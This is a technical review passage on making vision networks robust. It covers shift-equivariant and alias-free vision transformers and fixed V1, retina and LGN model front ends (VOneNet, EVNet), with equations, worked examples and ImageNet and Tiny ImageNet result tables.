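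In a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, moving the picture by 16 pixels moves every patch to the next position, but moving it by one pixel changes the contents of every patch. A one-pixel shift is one sixteenth of a position in the grid of tokens, the vectors that represent the patches. Most whole-pixel shifts are therefore sub-sample shifts in this model, although handling such shifts may seem a refinement in a convolutional network.

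The tokens then pass through self-attention, which lets each token gather information from the others. Stack the $N$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$, with one column per channel. Three learned linear maps turn $X$ into queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, and the layer computes

$$\text{attention}(X) = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the number of channels in a query. The product $QK^\top$ is an $N$ by $N$ table that compares every token's query with every token's key. The softmax turns each row of the table into positive weights that sum to one, and each output token is the average of the values under those weights.

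Reordering the input tokens to full self-attention reorders its outputs in the same way. Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* that full self-attention therefore preserves equivariance to shifts by whole tokens. They attribute the failures to other parts of the network. The patch embedding samples on a fixed grid, and positional encodings, which mark each token's position, stay in place when the picture moves. Many faster transformers also compute attention only within fixed square windows, and a shift moves tokens from one window into another.

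Attention itself breaks exact shift invariance when the image shifts by a fraction of a token. The softmax applies an exponential to each attention score, which, like a ReLU, creates frequencies that the token grid cannot represent. The weighted averages therefore depend on exactly where the patches fall on the image.

Ding and colleagues adapt polyphase sampling to avoid fractional shifts. Before the patch embedding, their method finds the grid with the largest norm and shifts the image cyclically until that grid lines up with the corners of the patches. Any whole-pixel cyclic shift of the input then produces the same patches, moved by a whole number of tokens. They apply the same step before windowed attention and replace the positional encoding with a circularly padded convolution. On ImageNet, consistency under shifts of up to 15 pixels rose from 86.6% to 100% for a small vision transformer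 and from 91.3% to 100% for Twins, which uses windowed attention. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points for the small transformer and stayed the same for Twins.

*Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* applies similar changes to four other designs. It also measures distances between tokens around the ring, so that relative positions survive a cyclic shift. The paper tests consistency on ImageNet under both cyclic and crop shifts:

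| Transformer | Cyclic, ordinary | Cyclic, polyphase | Crop, ordinary | Crop, polyphase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 86.7% | 99.98% | 92.4% | 93.2% |
| SwinV2-T | 87.7% | 99.98% | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| CvT-13 | 86.9% | 100% | 92.8% | 93.4% |
| MViTv2-T | 90.0% | 100% | 93.9% | 94.1% |

The modified networks gain 10 to 13 points on cyclic shifts but only 0.2 to 0.8 on crop shifts, and each figure comes from a single training run. They also process 10 to 20% fewer images per second. The exact guarantee therefore has only a modest benefit for images from an ordinary camera.

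### Attention that commutes with shifts

The Alias-Free ViT of Michaeli and Soudry, published in October 2025, changes the attention layer itself. Its starting point is a linear form of attention without the softmax over tokens:

$$Q\, g(K^\top V).$$

The product $K^\top V$ compares channels instead of tokens. It is a matrix with one row and one column per channel, and $g$ can be any function of it.

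Michaeli and Soudry first show that this table doesn't change when the picture moves. Each entry multiplies one key channel $K_a$ by one value channel $V_b$ at every position and adds up the results. By Parseval's theorem, one can compute the same sum from the channels' frequencies:

$$K_a^\top V_b = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \hat K_a(\omega)\,\overline{\hat V_b(\omega)}\,d\omega,$$

where the hats mark Fourier transforms and the bar marks the complex conjugate. A shift by $\tau$ positions, whole or fractional, multiplies both transforms by the same phase factor $e^{i\omega\tau}$. Conjugation reverses the sign of the exponent in the second factor, so the product contains $e^{i\omega\tau}e^{-i\omega\tau} = 1$, and the integral stays the same.

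The three-value wave can serve as a check. If the key channel is [1, −0.5, −0.5] and the value channel is the same wave plus one, [2, 0.5, 0.5], their dot product is 2 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 1.5. Shifting both channels by half a position gives [0.5, −1, 0.5] and [1.5, 0, 1.5], whose dot product is also 0.75 + 0 + 0.75 = 1.5.

Because the table stays fixed, $g$ can be arbitrarily nonlinear. Each output channel is then a fixed-weight mixture of the query channels. These channels shift with the image, so the output does too.

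The network uses a variant of this formula, cross-covariance attention, taken from the XCiT transformer. It computes $V \operatorname{softmax}(\hat K^\top \hat Q/\tau')$, where the hats here mean that each channel has been scaled to unit length and $\tau'$ is a learned constant. The softmax now acts on a table of channel comparisons, so the same argument applies and the softmax does not break shift invariance.

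The other parts of the network also need changes. The patch embedding uses several convolutions with smaller strides and filters each one separately, because a single filter before a stride of 16 would remove nearly all the detail in the image. Normalisation uses one scale for the whole layer, as in the alias-free convnet. The network has no positional encoding, and removing it from the ordinary XCiT-Nano raised accuracy from 70.4% to 70.7%.

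The activation function prevents the Alias-Free ViT from being exactly shift invariant. Michaeli and Soudry keep GELU, the smooth relative of ReLU that XCiT already used, and place upsampling and filtering around it, which reduces aliasing but does not eliminate it. Replacing GELU with a polynomial would make the invariance exact, but it lowered the smaller network's accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%. The version they recommend is therefore very nearly invariant, and the proof covers its attention layers but not the whole network.

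### The Alias-Free ViT's results and cost

Michaeli and Soudry compared the alias-free networks with ordinary and polyphase versions of XCiT on ImageNet. The last column is worst-case accuracy over cyclic shifts in half-pixel steps of up to three pixels in each direction:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Worst case, half-pixel steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
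| XCiT-Nano | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% | 52.9% |
| With polyphase sampling | 68.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Alias-free | 70.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 69.5% |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 71.3% |
| With polyphase sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 78.2% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.1% |

Accuracy is almost unchanged, unlike in the alias-free ConvNeXt. Of the methods here, only polyphase sampling is 100% consistent on whole-pixel shifts, but on half-pixel shifts the alias-free networks lead by 11.2 points for the nano model and 5.4 for the small one. Under crop shifts and bilinear sub-pixel shifts, they also had the highest worst-case accuracy of all networks tested, including Swin, CvT and a much larger standard vision transformer.

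The invariance did not reliably help with small datasets. When trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, the small alias-free network reached 83.4% and the ordinary one reached 85.3%. When both started from their ImageNet weights, the alias-free network was slightly ahead, at 85.8% against 85.6%.

Training the small alias-free model took 487 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 69 for the ordinary version and 98 with polyphase sampling. The alias-free changes add no parameters, and most of the extra time goes into the Fourier transforms for upsampling and downsampling. They improve consistency on whole-pixel cyclic shifts by about eight points, but polyphase sampling improves it slightly more with much less training time. The reasons to use the alias-free version are therefore its handling of sub-pixel shifts and its better results under realistic shifts.

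### No measured gain on corruptions

These guarantees have brought no measured gain on ImageNet-C. Chaman and Dokmanić tested erased patches and inverted pictures instead, and Michaeli and Soudry tested only shifts. The closest experiment is in the longer version of the alias-free convnet paper, where Michaeli and colleagues applied sub-pixel shifts to ImageNet-C images and looked for the worst shift.

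The alias-free network lost no accuracy to the shifts at any corruption severity. The ordinary and polyphase networks lost more as the corruption grew, from 5% of their accuracy to as much as 23% at the highest severity. Michaeli and colleagues attribute this loss to the alias-free network in one sentence, but their figure and the rest of their argument make clear that it belongs to the others. Corruption thus weakens learned stability but not built-in stability. They do not claim that their network classifies unshifted corrupted pictures better.

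The proofs give no reason to expect exact shift invariance to improve robustness to corruptions. If $X'$ is a corrupted copy of $X$, a guarantee ensures that $f(S_\delta X') = f(X')$, but $f(X')$ can still differ from $f(X)$. Polyphase sampling does not filter, so fine noise passes through to the coarser grid. The alias-free networks do filter and might suppress some noise, as blur pooling does, but any such gain would come from the filters, not the invariance.

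## A fixed model of primary visual cortex as the first layer

Anti-aliasing changes how a network samples its feature maps, but the network still learns its first layer's filters. In a VOneNet, the first layer is instead a fixed model of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. This layer is called the VOneBlock, and an ordinary trained backbone follows it. Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. They had noticed that the networks hardest to fool with deliberately altered images had early layers that best predicted the responses of neurons in macaque V1, according to *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions* (Baidya, Dapello and colleagues, 2021).

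### What V1 cells respond to

A V1 neuron responds to only a small region of the visual field, called its receptive field. Within that region, it fires most for edges or stripes at a particular orientation and spacing, and it fires less the further they rotate from that orientation. Neuroscientists measure the response to both properties with gratings, which are parallel stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave. They express the spacing of the stripes as spatial frequency, in cycles per degree of visual angle, where one degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.

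A network's input is measured in pixels, not degrees of visual angle, so using the model requires an assumption about how many degrees an image spans. The original VOneNet treats a 224-pixel image as 8 degrees wide, or 28 pixels per degree. The model's highest preferred spatial frequency, 5.6 cycles per degree, is then 0.2 cycles per pixel.

Hubel and Wiesel divided V1 neurons into simple and complex cells in 1962. Both kinds respond best to stripes of a certain orientation and spacing. A simple cell also needs the light and dark stripes to fall on the right parts of its receptive field, whereas a complex cell responds about equally wherever they fall within it. According to *From receptive profiles to a metric model of V1* (2018), a single linear filter describes a simple cell well but cannot account for a complex one.

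### The filters and the two kinds of cell

The usual filter for a simple cell is a Gabor filter, a grating that fades out in all directions under a bell-shaped envelope. *A model of figure ground organization incorporating local and global cues* (2020) gives the cosine version as

$$w_{\cos}(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{X^2+\gamma^2Y^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos(\omega X),$$

where $\theta$ is the preferred orientation and $(X, Y)$ is the pixel's position along axes turned by that angle, so that $X = y\sin\theta + x\cos\theta$ and $Y = y\cos\theta - x\sin\theta$. The preferred frequency is $f = \omega/2\pi$, $\sigma$ sets the width of the envelope, and $\gamma$ sets how elongated it is. Replacing the cosine with a sine gives a partner filter, $w_{\sin}$, whose stripes sit a quarter of a cycle away. Two such filters form a quadrature pair.

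Let $L_{\cos}$ and $L_{\sin}$ be the responses of the two filters at one position, each the sum of the pixels multiplied by the filter's weights. The simple cell is a rectified filter, since a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero spikes:

$$S = \max(0,\ L_{\cos}).$$

The standard model of a complex cell adds the squares of the two responses:

$$C = L_{\cos}^2 + L_{\sin}^2.$$

*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) calls this the energy model. Taking the square root of the sum puts a complex cell's output on the same scale as a simple cell's and does not affect the complex cell's response to shifts.

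A one-dimensional example shows how the two cells differ. Take a grating that repeats every four pixels, and use the blur filter [1,4,6,4,1] as the envelope. Multiplying the envelope by a cosine and a sine of the same period, and dividing by 8, gives the quadrature pair

$$w_{\cos} = [-1,0,6,0,-1]/8, \qquad w_{\sin} = [0,-4,0,4,0]/8.$$

The table follows the grating as it slides to the right beneath the two filters:

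| Shift in pixels | Grating under the filters | $L_{\cos}$ | $L_{\sin}$ | Simple cell | Complex cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.71, −0.71, 0.71, 0.71, −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The simple cell stops responding after a one-pixel shift, while the complex cell's response does not change. *A Differential Model of the Complex Cell* (2020) states the general rule behind this, that the two filters' responses to a sine wave differ in phase by a quarter cycle. If one response is $\cos\varphi$, the other is $\sin\varphi$, and their squares always add to 1.

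The rule requires both filters to respond equally strongly, which depends on the envelope. Here they do, because the envelope [1,4,6,4,1] completely removes waves at twice the grating's frequency. A Gaussian envelope that spans very little of a cycle doesn't completely remove these waves, so the two filters differ in strength. If its standard deviation is $n$ cycles of the grating, the strengths of the cosine and sine filters are in the ratio $1+r$ to $1-r$, with $r = e^{-8\pi^2n^2}$. At $n = 0.5$ the difference is negligible. At $n = 0.1$, the narrowest envelope in the VOneBlock, $r$ is 0.45 and the sine filter is only 38% as strong as the cosine filter, so the complex cell's response depends on phase.

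Even with a perfect quadrature pair, a complex cell is invariant only to local shifts. Its response stays constant as a uniform grating shifts, but it changes when an object moves into or out of the cell's receptive field.

### Noise that follows the signal

A real neuron fires a different number of spikes each time the same picture appears. In awake monkeys, the variance of the count is roughly equal to its mean, as in a Poisson distribution. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, write the VOneBlock's version of this as

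$$\tilde z = z + \frac{\varepsilon}{a}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0,\ az+b), \qquad a = 0.35,\quad b = 0.07,$$

where $z$ is a cell's response and $az+b$ is the variance of the noise. The same expression converts the response into the mean number of spikes that a V1 neuron fires in 25 milliseconds, with $b$ as the firing that occurs without any stimulus. Dividing by $a$ converts the noise back to the scale of the response.

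The noise is large relative to the signal. A response of 4 corresponds to 1.47 spikes, so its noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.47}/0.35$, or about 3.5. For a response of 1, the standard deviation is about 1.9, nearly twice the signal. The backbone can still recognise images because it combines hundreds of such cells at thousands of positions. The block draws new noise each time it processes an image, during both training and inference, so a VOneNet can return two different labels for the same image.

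### How the block fits into a network

In ResNet-50, the VOneBlock replaces the first convolution, its normalisation and ReLU, and the max pooling layer. It has 256 simple-cell channels and 256 complex-cell channels, and a trainable 1 by 1 convolution reduces these to the 64 channels that the next layer takes as input. Training updates this convolution and everything after it, but not the Gabor filters.

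The block does not prevent aliasing. It samples every fourth pixel, as the layers it replaces did, and this spacing can represent only frequencies below 0.125 cycles per pixel. In the original model, that limit is 3.5 cycles per degree, but the filters are tuned to frequencies of up to 5.6. The responses of simple cells tuned to frequencies above the limit therefore alias. Complex cells are less affected, because their response to a grating is the same at every position, so sampling does not distort it.

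### Drawing the filters from measured cells

Each filter in the bank has a fixed orientation, frequency and envelope, drawn at random from distributions measured in macaque V1. Orientation is independent of the other properties, but the envelope's width and length vary together, and both depend on the frequency.

Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) tested whether these distributions matter in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*. They compared the measured distributions with uniform ones over the same ranges, using Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images 64 pixels wide. The backbone was ResNet-18, and they left out the noise so that only the filters differed. These are averages over four training runs, with corrupted accuracy averaged over the 15 corruptions of Tiny ImageNet-C:

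| Network | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 57.7% | 22.1% |
| Gabor filters, uniform sampling | 55.7% | 21.8% |
| Gabor filters, measured distributions | 56.6% | 23.9% |

Uniform sampling lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 8.7% relative to the measured distributions, and accuracy was lower on all 15 corruptions. With uniform sampling, the Gabor filters were no better than ResNet-18's learned filters, so replacing learned filters with Gabor filters is not enough by itself.

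Barbulescu and colleagues conclude that the model has to match the statistics of real V1 cells, but they tried only one alternative, the uniform bank. It contains many filters with a high frequency and a narrow envelope, which the measured distributions almost exclude. At 8 cycles per degree and $n = 0.1$, the envelope's standard deviation is 0.4 pixels on these images, so the filter covers little more than a single pixel and doesn't average out noise. They estimate that high-frequency filters with small receptive fields have the greatest influence on the later layers of the uniform network. Excluding those filters might recover much of the difference without any data from monkeys.

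The benefit also depends on the backbone. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, put the same kind of noise-free block in front of two networks on Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy on corrupted images rose by a relative 10.3% with ResNet-18 but only 2.8%, or about half a percentage point, with VGG-16.

### Eight variants on Tiny ImageNet

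Baidya and colleagues changed one part of the block at a time to find out which corruptions each part affects. Three variants restrict the filters to low frequencies (below 2 cycles per degree), middle frequencies (2 to 5.6) or high frequencies (above 5.6). One variant has only simple cells and another only complex cells. Two more change the noise, one by halving it and the other by removing it. Including the standard block, there are eight versions, all with a ResNet-18 backbone.

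To make the comparison fair, they also removed a stride from the ordinary ResNet-18's first layer, since the VOneBlock halves the resolution twice on ImageNet but only once on these small images. This raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 50.5% to 58.9%. Without that change, the 52.3% reached with the standard VOneBlock would have looked like an improvement.

Averaging their accuracies within each corruption group gives:

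| First layer | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 58.9% | 21.6% | 17.9% | 25.5% | 27.2% |
| Standard VOneBlock | 52.3% | 29.3% | 19.5% | 24.0% | 26.6% |
| Half noise | 54.4% | 28.1% | 19.6% | 25.8% | 27.9% |
| No noise | 56.0% | 24.2% | 18.2% | 26.7% | 27.5% |
| Low frequencies | 39.0% | 31.3% | 33.5% | 19.0% | 26.6% |
| Middle frequencies | 49.3% | 31.4% | 31.4% | 25.7% | 32.0% |
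| High frequencies | 54.6% | 26.2% | 16.6% | 23.7% | 25.5% |
| Simple cells only | 52.8% | 32.0% | 21.6% | 25.3% | 28.0% |
| Complex cells only | 47.9% | 24.3% | 14.7% | 16.8% | 22.1% |

Baidya and colleagues report that no variant beats ResNet-18 in all four groups. On these plain averages, the half-noise, no-noise and middle-frequency versions do beat it in all four, but each version's smallest lead is 0.3 points or less. Differences that small could easily come from chance in training, so their conclusion that every variant involves a tradeoff is still reasonable. All eight variants are also less accurate than ResNet-18 on clean images.

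High frequencies improve accuracy on clean images but reduce it on blurred and noisy ones. The low-frequency network is nearly twice as accurate as ResNet-18 on blurred images, because blur removes detail that this network doesn't use. But it loses 20 points on clean images, where that detail helps. The middle-frequency network has a better tradeoff. It averages 30.0% accuracy over all 15 corruptions, compared with 23.2% for ResNet-18, and loses about half as much clean accuracy as the low-frequency network.

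The network with only simple cells does better than the standard block in every column, and the one with only complex cells does worse. This is surprising if V1's robustness comes from tolerance to small shifts. One possible reason is that a complex cell responds identically to dark-to-light and light-to-dark edges and discards an edge's exact position, so later layers cannot recover that information. Baidya and colleagues note that complex cells had previously helped against adversarial attacks, so their value depends on the type of disturbance.

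The block's noise, which is modelled on that of real neurons, accounts for most of its benefit on noisy images. Accuracy on them is 2.6 points above ResNet-18's without the noise and 7.7 points above with it. But the noise lowers accuracy on weather corruptions, most of all on fog, where accuracy falls from 22.4% to 17.7%. Fog reduces contrast, which weakens the filters' responses. In the formula above, cutting a response from 4 to 1 reduces the noise only by about half, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls from about 1.2 to 0.5, which would explain the lower accuracy on fog.

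### Averaging the variants and distilling them

Because the variants fail on different corruptions, Baidya and colleagues combined all eight by averaging their class scores. The ensemble matched ResNet-18 on clean images, at 59.3%, and was more accurate in every corruption group, by 17% to 60% in relative terms. The overall gain was 38%, compared with 11% from training ResNet-18 on images with added Gaussian noise.

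The 38% gives each of the four groups equal weight. Counting each corruption equally, as mCE does, accuracy rises from 23.2% to 31.0%, a relative gain of 34%. The ensemble also needs eight networks, and averaging eight networks of any kind usually helps. Baidya and colleagues therefore built two control ensembles, each from eight training runs of a single design:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Mean corrupted accuracy |
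|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 58.9% | 23.2% |
| Eight ResNet-18s | 62.9% | 25.3% |
| Eight standard VOneNets | 56.8% | 27.9% |
| Eight different VOneNets | 59.3% | 31.0% |

The ensemble of eight variants is 5.7 points more accurate than an ensemble of eight ResNet-18s on corrupted images and 3.6 points less accurate on clean ones. It also outperforms an ensemble of eight copies of the standard VOneNet, which shows that the differences between the front ends improve accuracy beyond the effect of averaging. However, the middle-frequency network alone comes within a point of the full ensemble on corrupted images. The other seven networks mainly improve accuracy on clean images, by ten points, and on weather corruptions, by more than four.

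To avoid running eight networks, Baidya and colleagues tried distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the class probabilities of another model, here the ensemble. Distillation made little difference to an ordinary ResNet-18 or to the standard VOneNet. The noise-free VOneNet improved on every group of corruptions and ended 13% above ResNet-18 overall, though about a third of that lead existed before distillation. The distilled network reaches 57.8% accuracy on clean images and 26.3% on corrupted ones, where it keeps less than half of the ensemble's gain.

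### VOneResNet-50 on ImageNet

Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) retrained the design at full size for *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, mainly as a baseline for a model that adds the stages before V1. They made the picture 7 degrees wide instead of 8, extended the filters to 8 cycles per degree, and scaled the noise to a 50-millisecond window in which the average cell fires 0.655 spikes. Their VOneResNet-50 is about a point more accurate on clean images than the original. They trained it and an ordinary ResNet-50 three times each, without extra data augmentation:

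| Test images | ResNet-50 | VOneResNet-50 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.4% | 72.9% | −2.5 |
| All 15 corruptions | 38.8% | 40.4% | +1.6 |
| Noise | 29.2% | 35.9% | +6.7 |
| Blur | 34.6% | 34.8% | +0.2 |
| Weather | 36.1% | 32.6% | −3.5 |
| Digital | 49.5% | 52.2% | +2.7 |

As on Tiny ImageNet, the block produces a large gain on noise, a loss on weather and almost no change on blur. The group figures match the overall means only if the weather group has three corruptions and the digital group five, so brightness probably counts as digital here. If so, the average over the twelve corruptions other than noise rises only from 41.2% to 41.5%. Nearly all of the block's benefit on ImageNet-C therefore comes from the three noise corruptions, which most resemble the noise it adds in training.

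On corrupted images, Zhang's widest blur filter gained 2.4 points over a similar ResNet-50 baseline, without losing accuracy on clean images. The VOneBlock did better than the blur filter only on noise corruptions, where blur pooling gained just 4.4 points. The experiments used different training code, so differences of a point or two are uncertain, but the results give no reason to prefer the V1 model for corruptions in general.

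The block improved accuracy more on pictures in unfamiliar styles, raising the average over five sets of cartoons, drawings, sketches and other renditions from 33.4% to 37.1%. Most of this gain came from coloured-pencil versions of ImageNet photographs, where accuracy rose from 20.9% to 30.5%, while accuracy on black-and-white sketches stayed at about 23%. Some test images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. When a network's answer matched one of the two objects, it matched the shape 31.6% of the time for VOneResNet-50 and 18.8% for ResNet-50.

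Its first stage also resembles V1 more closely. On Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks that compare networks with recordings from primates, the score for predicting individual V1 neurons' responses rose from 0.271 to 0.375. The network did not improve on surround modulation, the way stimuli outside a cell's receptive field alter its response, because the VOneBlock has no mechanism for it.

The gain is much larger against small adversarial perturbations, which an attacker computes from the network's gradients to cause an error. When Piper and colleagues allowed changes of up to a quarter of one brightness level out of 255, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 23.4% and VOneResNet-50's only to 62.6%. At one full level the figures were 0.4% and 30.4%, but at four levels VOneResNet-50 was down to 1.2%. Random noise can make a network look robust by hiding the gradients that the attack needs, a problem called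 gradient masking. Piper and colleagues therefore averaged each gradient over ten passes. They found that using 64 passes made the attack only marginally stronger and that extra attack steps stopped helping after about 32. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) ran similar checks on the original VOneResNet-50. Its accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the attacks grew, which suggests that the gradients were informative. They also found that the block's noisy responses to a slightly altered picture overlap with its noisy responses to the original, and that the overlap shrinks as the alteration grows. This fits Su and Kempe's results with changes of up to eight brightness levels, the usual test on CIFAR-10, where a small VOneNet kept 9.5% accuracy, compared with 31.5% for a similar network trained on adversarial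 images.

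## Adding the retina, thalamus and normalization

The retina filters visual signals, and the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus, passes them on to V1. A VOneNet skips both stages and applies its V1 filters directly to the pixels. Piper and colleagues (2025) put a fixed model of the retina and LGN, the SubcorticalBlock, in front of the VOneBlock and called the combined design an Early Vision Network, or EVNet. If each stage of early vision adds its own robustness, an EVNet should be more robust than a VOneNet, and removing either stage should make it less robust.

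### Four operations in two pathways

The SubcorticalBlock has two parallel pathways, named after two types of LGN cell. Parvocellular (P) cells have small receptive fields and are sensitive to colour differences. Magnocellular (M) cells have larger receptive fields and are insensitive to colour, and their responses level off at lower contrast. The model has three P channels (red against green, green against red, and blue against yellow) and one M channel. Each pathway applies light adaptation, a centre-surround filter, contrast normalization and noise, in that order.

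Light adaptation subtracts the image's mean brightness $\bar x$ from every pixel and divides the result by the same mean:

$$x_{\text{LA}} = \frac{x - \bar x}{\bar x}.$$

If half the pixels in an image have the value 100 and half have the value 200, the mean is 150 and the outputs are −0.33 and 0.33. Doubling the light doubles the pixel values and the mean, so the outputs stay the same. An image of uniform brightness gives zero everywhere.

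The centre-surround filter is a difference of Gaussians (DoG), a narrow bell-shaped centre minus a wide, shallow surround:

$$w(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{r_c^2}\right) - \frac{k_s}{k_c}\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{r_s^2}\right),$$

where $r_c$ and $r_s$ are the two radii and $k_s/k_c$ is the height of the surround relative to the centre. A small version shows how a surround can cancel uniform brightness. With the blur filter [1,2,1]/4 as the centre and the wider [1,4,6,4,1]/16 as the surround, the difference is

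$$[-1,\ 0,\ 2,\ 0,\ -1]/16.$$

Its weights sum to zero, so equal pixels cancel. Applied to raw pixel values, it gives:

| Row of pixels, continuing at both ends | Output |
|---|---|
| 100 everywhere | 0 everywhere |
| 200 everywhere | 0 everywhere |
| Edge from 100 to 200 | 0, 0, −6.25, −6.25, 6.25, 6.25, 0, 0 |
| Edge from 150 to 250 | 0, 0, −6.25, −6.25, 6.25, 6.25, 0, 0 |
| Edge from 200 to 400 | 0, 0, −12.5, −12.5, 12.5, 12.5, 0, 0 |

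Subtracting the surround removes brightness added equally to every pixel, but it doesn't correct for stronger light, which multiplies the pixel values. The division in light adaptation corrects for that.

The cancellation is complete only if the centre and surround have equal total weight, which they do not in an EVNet's M filter. Its surround is seven times as wide as its centre but only 0.4% as high. The total weight of a two-dimensional Gaussian grows with the square of its radius, so the surround has about a fifth of the centre's weight (0.004 × 49 ≈ 0.2). In this pathway, light adaptation therefore removes most of the uniform brightness, and the surround mainly weakens slow variation across the image.

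Contrast normalization divides each filtered value by an estimate of the contrast around it:

$$x_{\text{CN}} = \frac{x_{\text{DoG}}}{\left(c_{50} + \sqrt{x_{\text{DoG}}^2 * w_{\text{CN}}}\right)^{n}}.$$

The asterisk denotes convolution with a Gaussian window $w_{\text{CN}}$, so the square root is a local average of the filtered values' magnitude. The constant $c_{50}$ keeps the denominator from approaching zero where contrast is low, and $n$ sets the strength of the division. If all values in a neighbourhood have magnitude $c$ and the window's weights sum to one, the output in the P pathway, where $c_{50} = 1$ and $n = 1$, has magnitude $c/(1+c)$. Raising $c$ from 0.1 to 0.4 then multiplies the output by 3.1. In the M pathway, where $c_{50} = 0.19$ and $n = 0.81$, the same change multiplies it by only 2.25.

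The final operation adds Gaussian noise. Spike counts vary less from trial to trial in the retina and LGN than in V1. Piper and colleagues add noise after both blocks but keep the total noise at the V1 stage the same as in the VOneNet, with a variance equal to the mean. This makes the two networks easier to compare.

### Fitting the block to recorded cells

The filters are fixed during training on images, so Piper and colleagues chose their parameters by simulating published experiments on macaques. They showed the model gratings of various sizes, spacings and contrasts, moved each grating through 12 positions, and measured how strongly the response rose and fell with the stripes. From these responses they calculated six properties that neuroscientists had reported for real LGN cells.

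The fit minimises

$$\mathcal L = \sum_{i=1}^{6}\left[\log_2\frac{R_i}{\bar r_i}\right]^2,$$

where $R_i$ is the model's value for property $i$ and $\bar r_i$ is the mean over recorded cells. A value twice as large as the target adds 1 to the loss, and so does a value half as large. For each pathway, Piper and colleagues tried 640 parameter settings with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses earlier results to choose the next setting. Classification accuracy played no part in the search.

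| Property | P cells, recorded | P cells, model | M cells, recorded | M cells, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre radius (degrees) | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| Surround radius (degrees) | 0.279 | 0.289 | 0.602 | 0.620 |
| Excitation radius (degrees) | 0.236 | 0.094 | 0.289 | 0.125 |
| Inhibition radius (degrees) | 0.564 | 0.226 | 0.869 | 0.609 |
| Suppression index | 0.808 | 0.710 | 0.719 | 0.610 |
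| Saturation index | 0.095 | 0.200 | 0.365 | 0.410 |

The suppression index measures how much a large grating weakens the response, and the saturation index measures how far the response levels off at high contrast. The centre and surround radii are within 4% of their targets, but the excitation radii, measured by varying the grating's size, are less than half the recorded values, and P cells saturate twice as much as they should. Several parameters ended at the edge of their permitted range, including the width of the normalization window in both pathways, so a wider search might have found a better fit.

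Light adaptation originally used a local average, but the search kept widening the averaging window until it covered nearly the whole image. Piper and colleagues then replaced the local average with the global mean, which requires less computation.

### ImageNet results

With a ResNet-50 backbone, the EVNet averaged 41.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 38.8% for ResNet-50 and 40.4% for the VOneNet. Its accuracy on clean images was 70.4%, compared with ResNet-50's 75.4%. It gained 10.4 points on noise, 4.0 on digital corruptions and 2.9 on blur, but lost 5.5 on weather, where its accuracy was 30.6%. Noise makes up a fifth of the benchmark but accounts for about two thirds of the net gain. The average gain over the other twelve corruptions is just over one point.

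Piper and colleagues' abstract gives a larger figure, a 9.3% improvement on an aggregate benchmark that weights adversarial attacks, corruptions and unfamiliar styles equally. The score rose by 9.3 percentage points, from 26.8 to 36.1. Accuracy under attack rose by 20 points, which accounts for more than two thirds of the improvement.

The EVNet also relied more on shape. Its shape bias, the rate at which it chose shape over texture when the two conflicted, was 48.9%, compared with 18.8% for ResNet-50 and 31.6% for the VOneNet. Its first stages also resembled V1 more closely. The score for surround modulation, which the VOneNet had not improved, rose from 0.373 to 0.614, although the score for predicting individual V1 neurons' responses fell slightly, from 0.375 to 0.364.

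### Removing one part at a time

Piper and colleagues then trained six versions of the EVNet with one part missing and a seventh with an extra connection from the SubcorticalBlock past the V1 stage. These are their accuracies, averaged over two training runs for the variants and three for the full networks:

| Network | All corruptions | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
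| ResNet-50 | 38.8% | 29.2% | 34.6% | 36.1% | 49.5% | 75.4% |
| VOneNet | 40.4% | 35.9% | 34.8% | 32.6% | 52.2% | 72.9% |
| Full EVNet | 41.9% | 39.6% | 37.5% | 30.6% | 53.5% | 70.4% |
| Without P cells | 34.9% | 42.7% | 26.8% | 19.6% | 45.7% | 60.7% |
| Without M cells | 42.1% | 41.1% | 37.7% | 30.6% | 53.3% | 70.3% |
| Without light adaptation | 40.4% | 35.2% | 37.9% | 29.2% | 52.2% | 69.8% |
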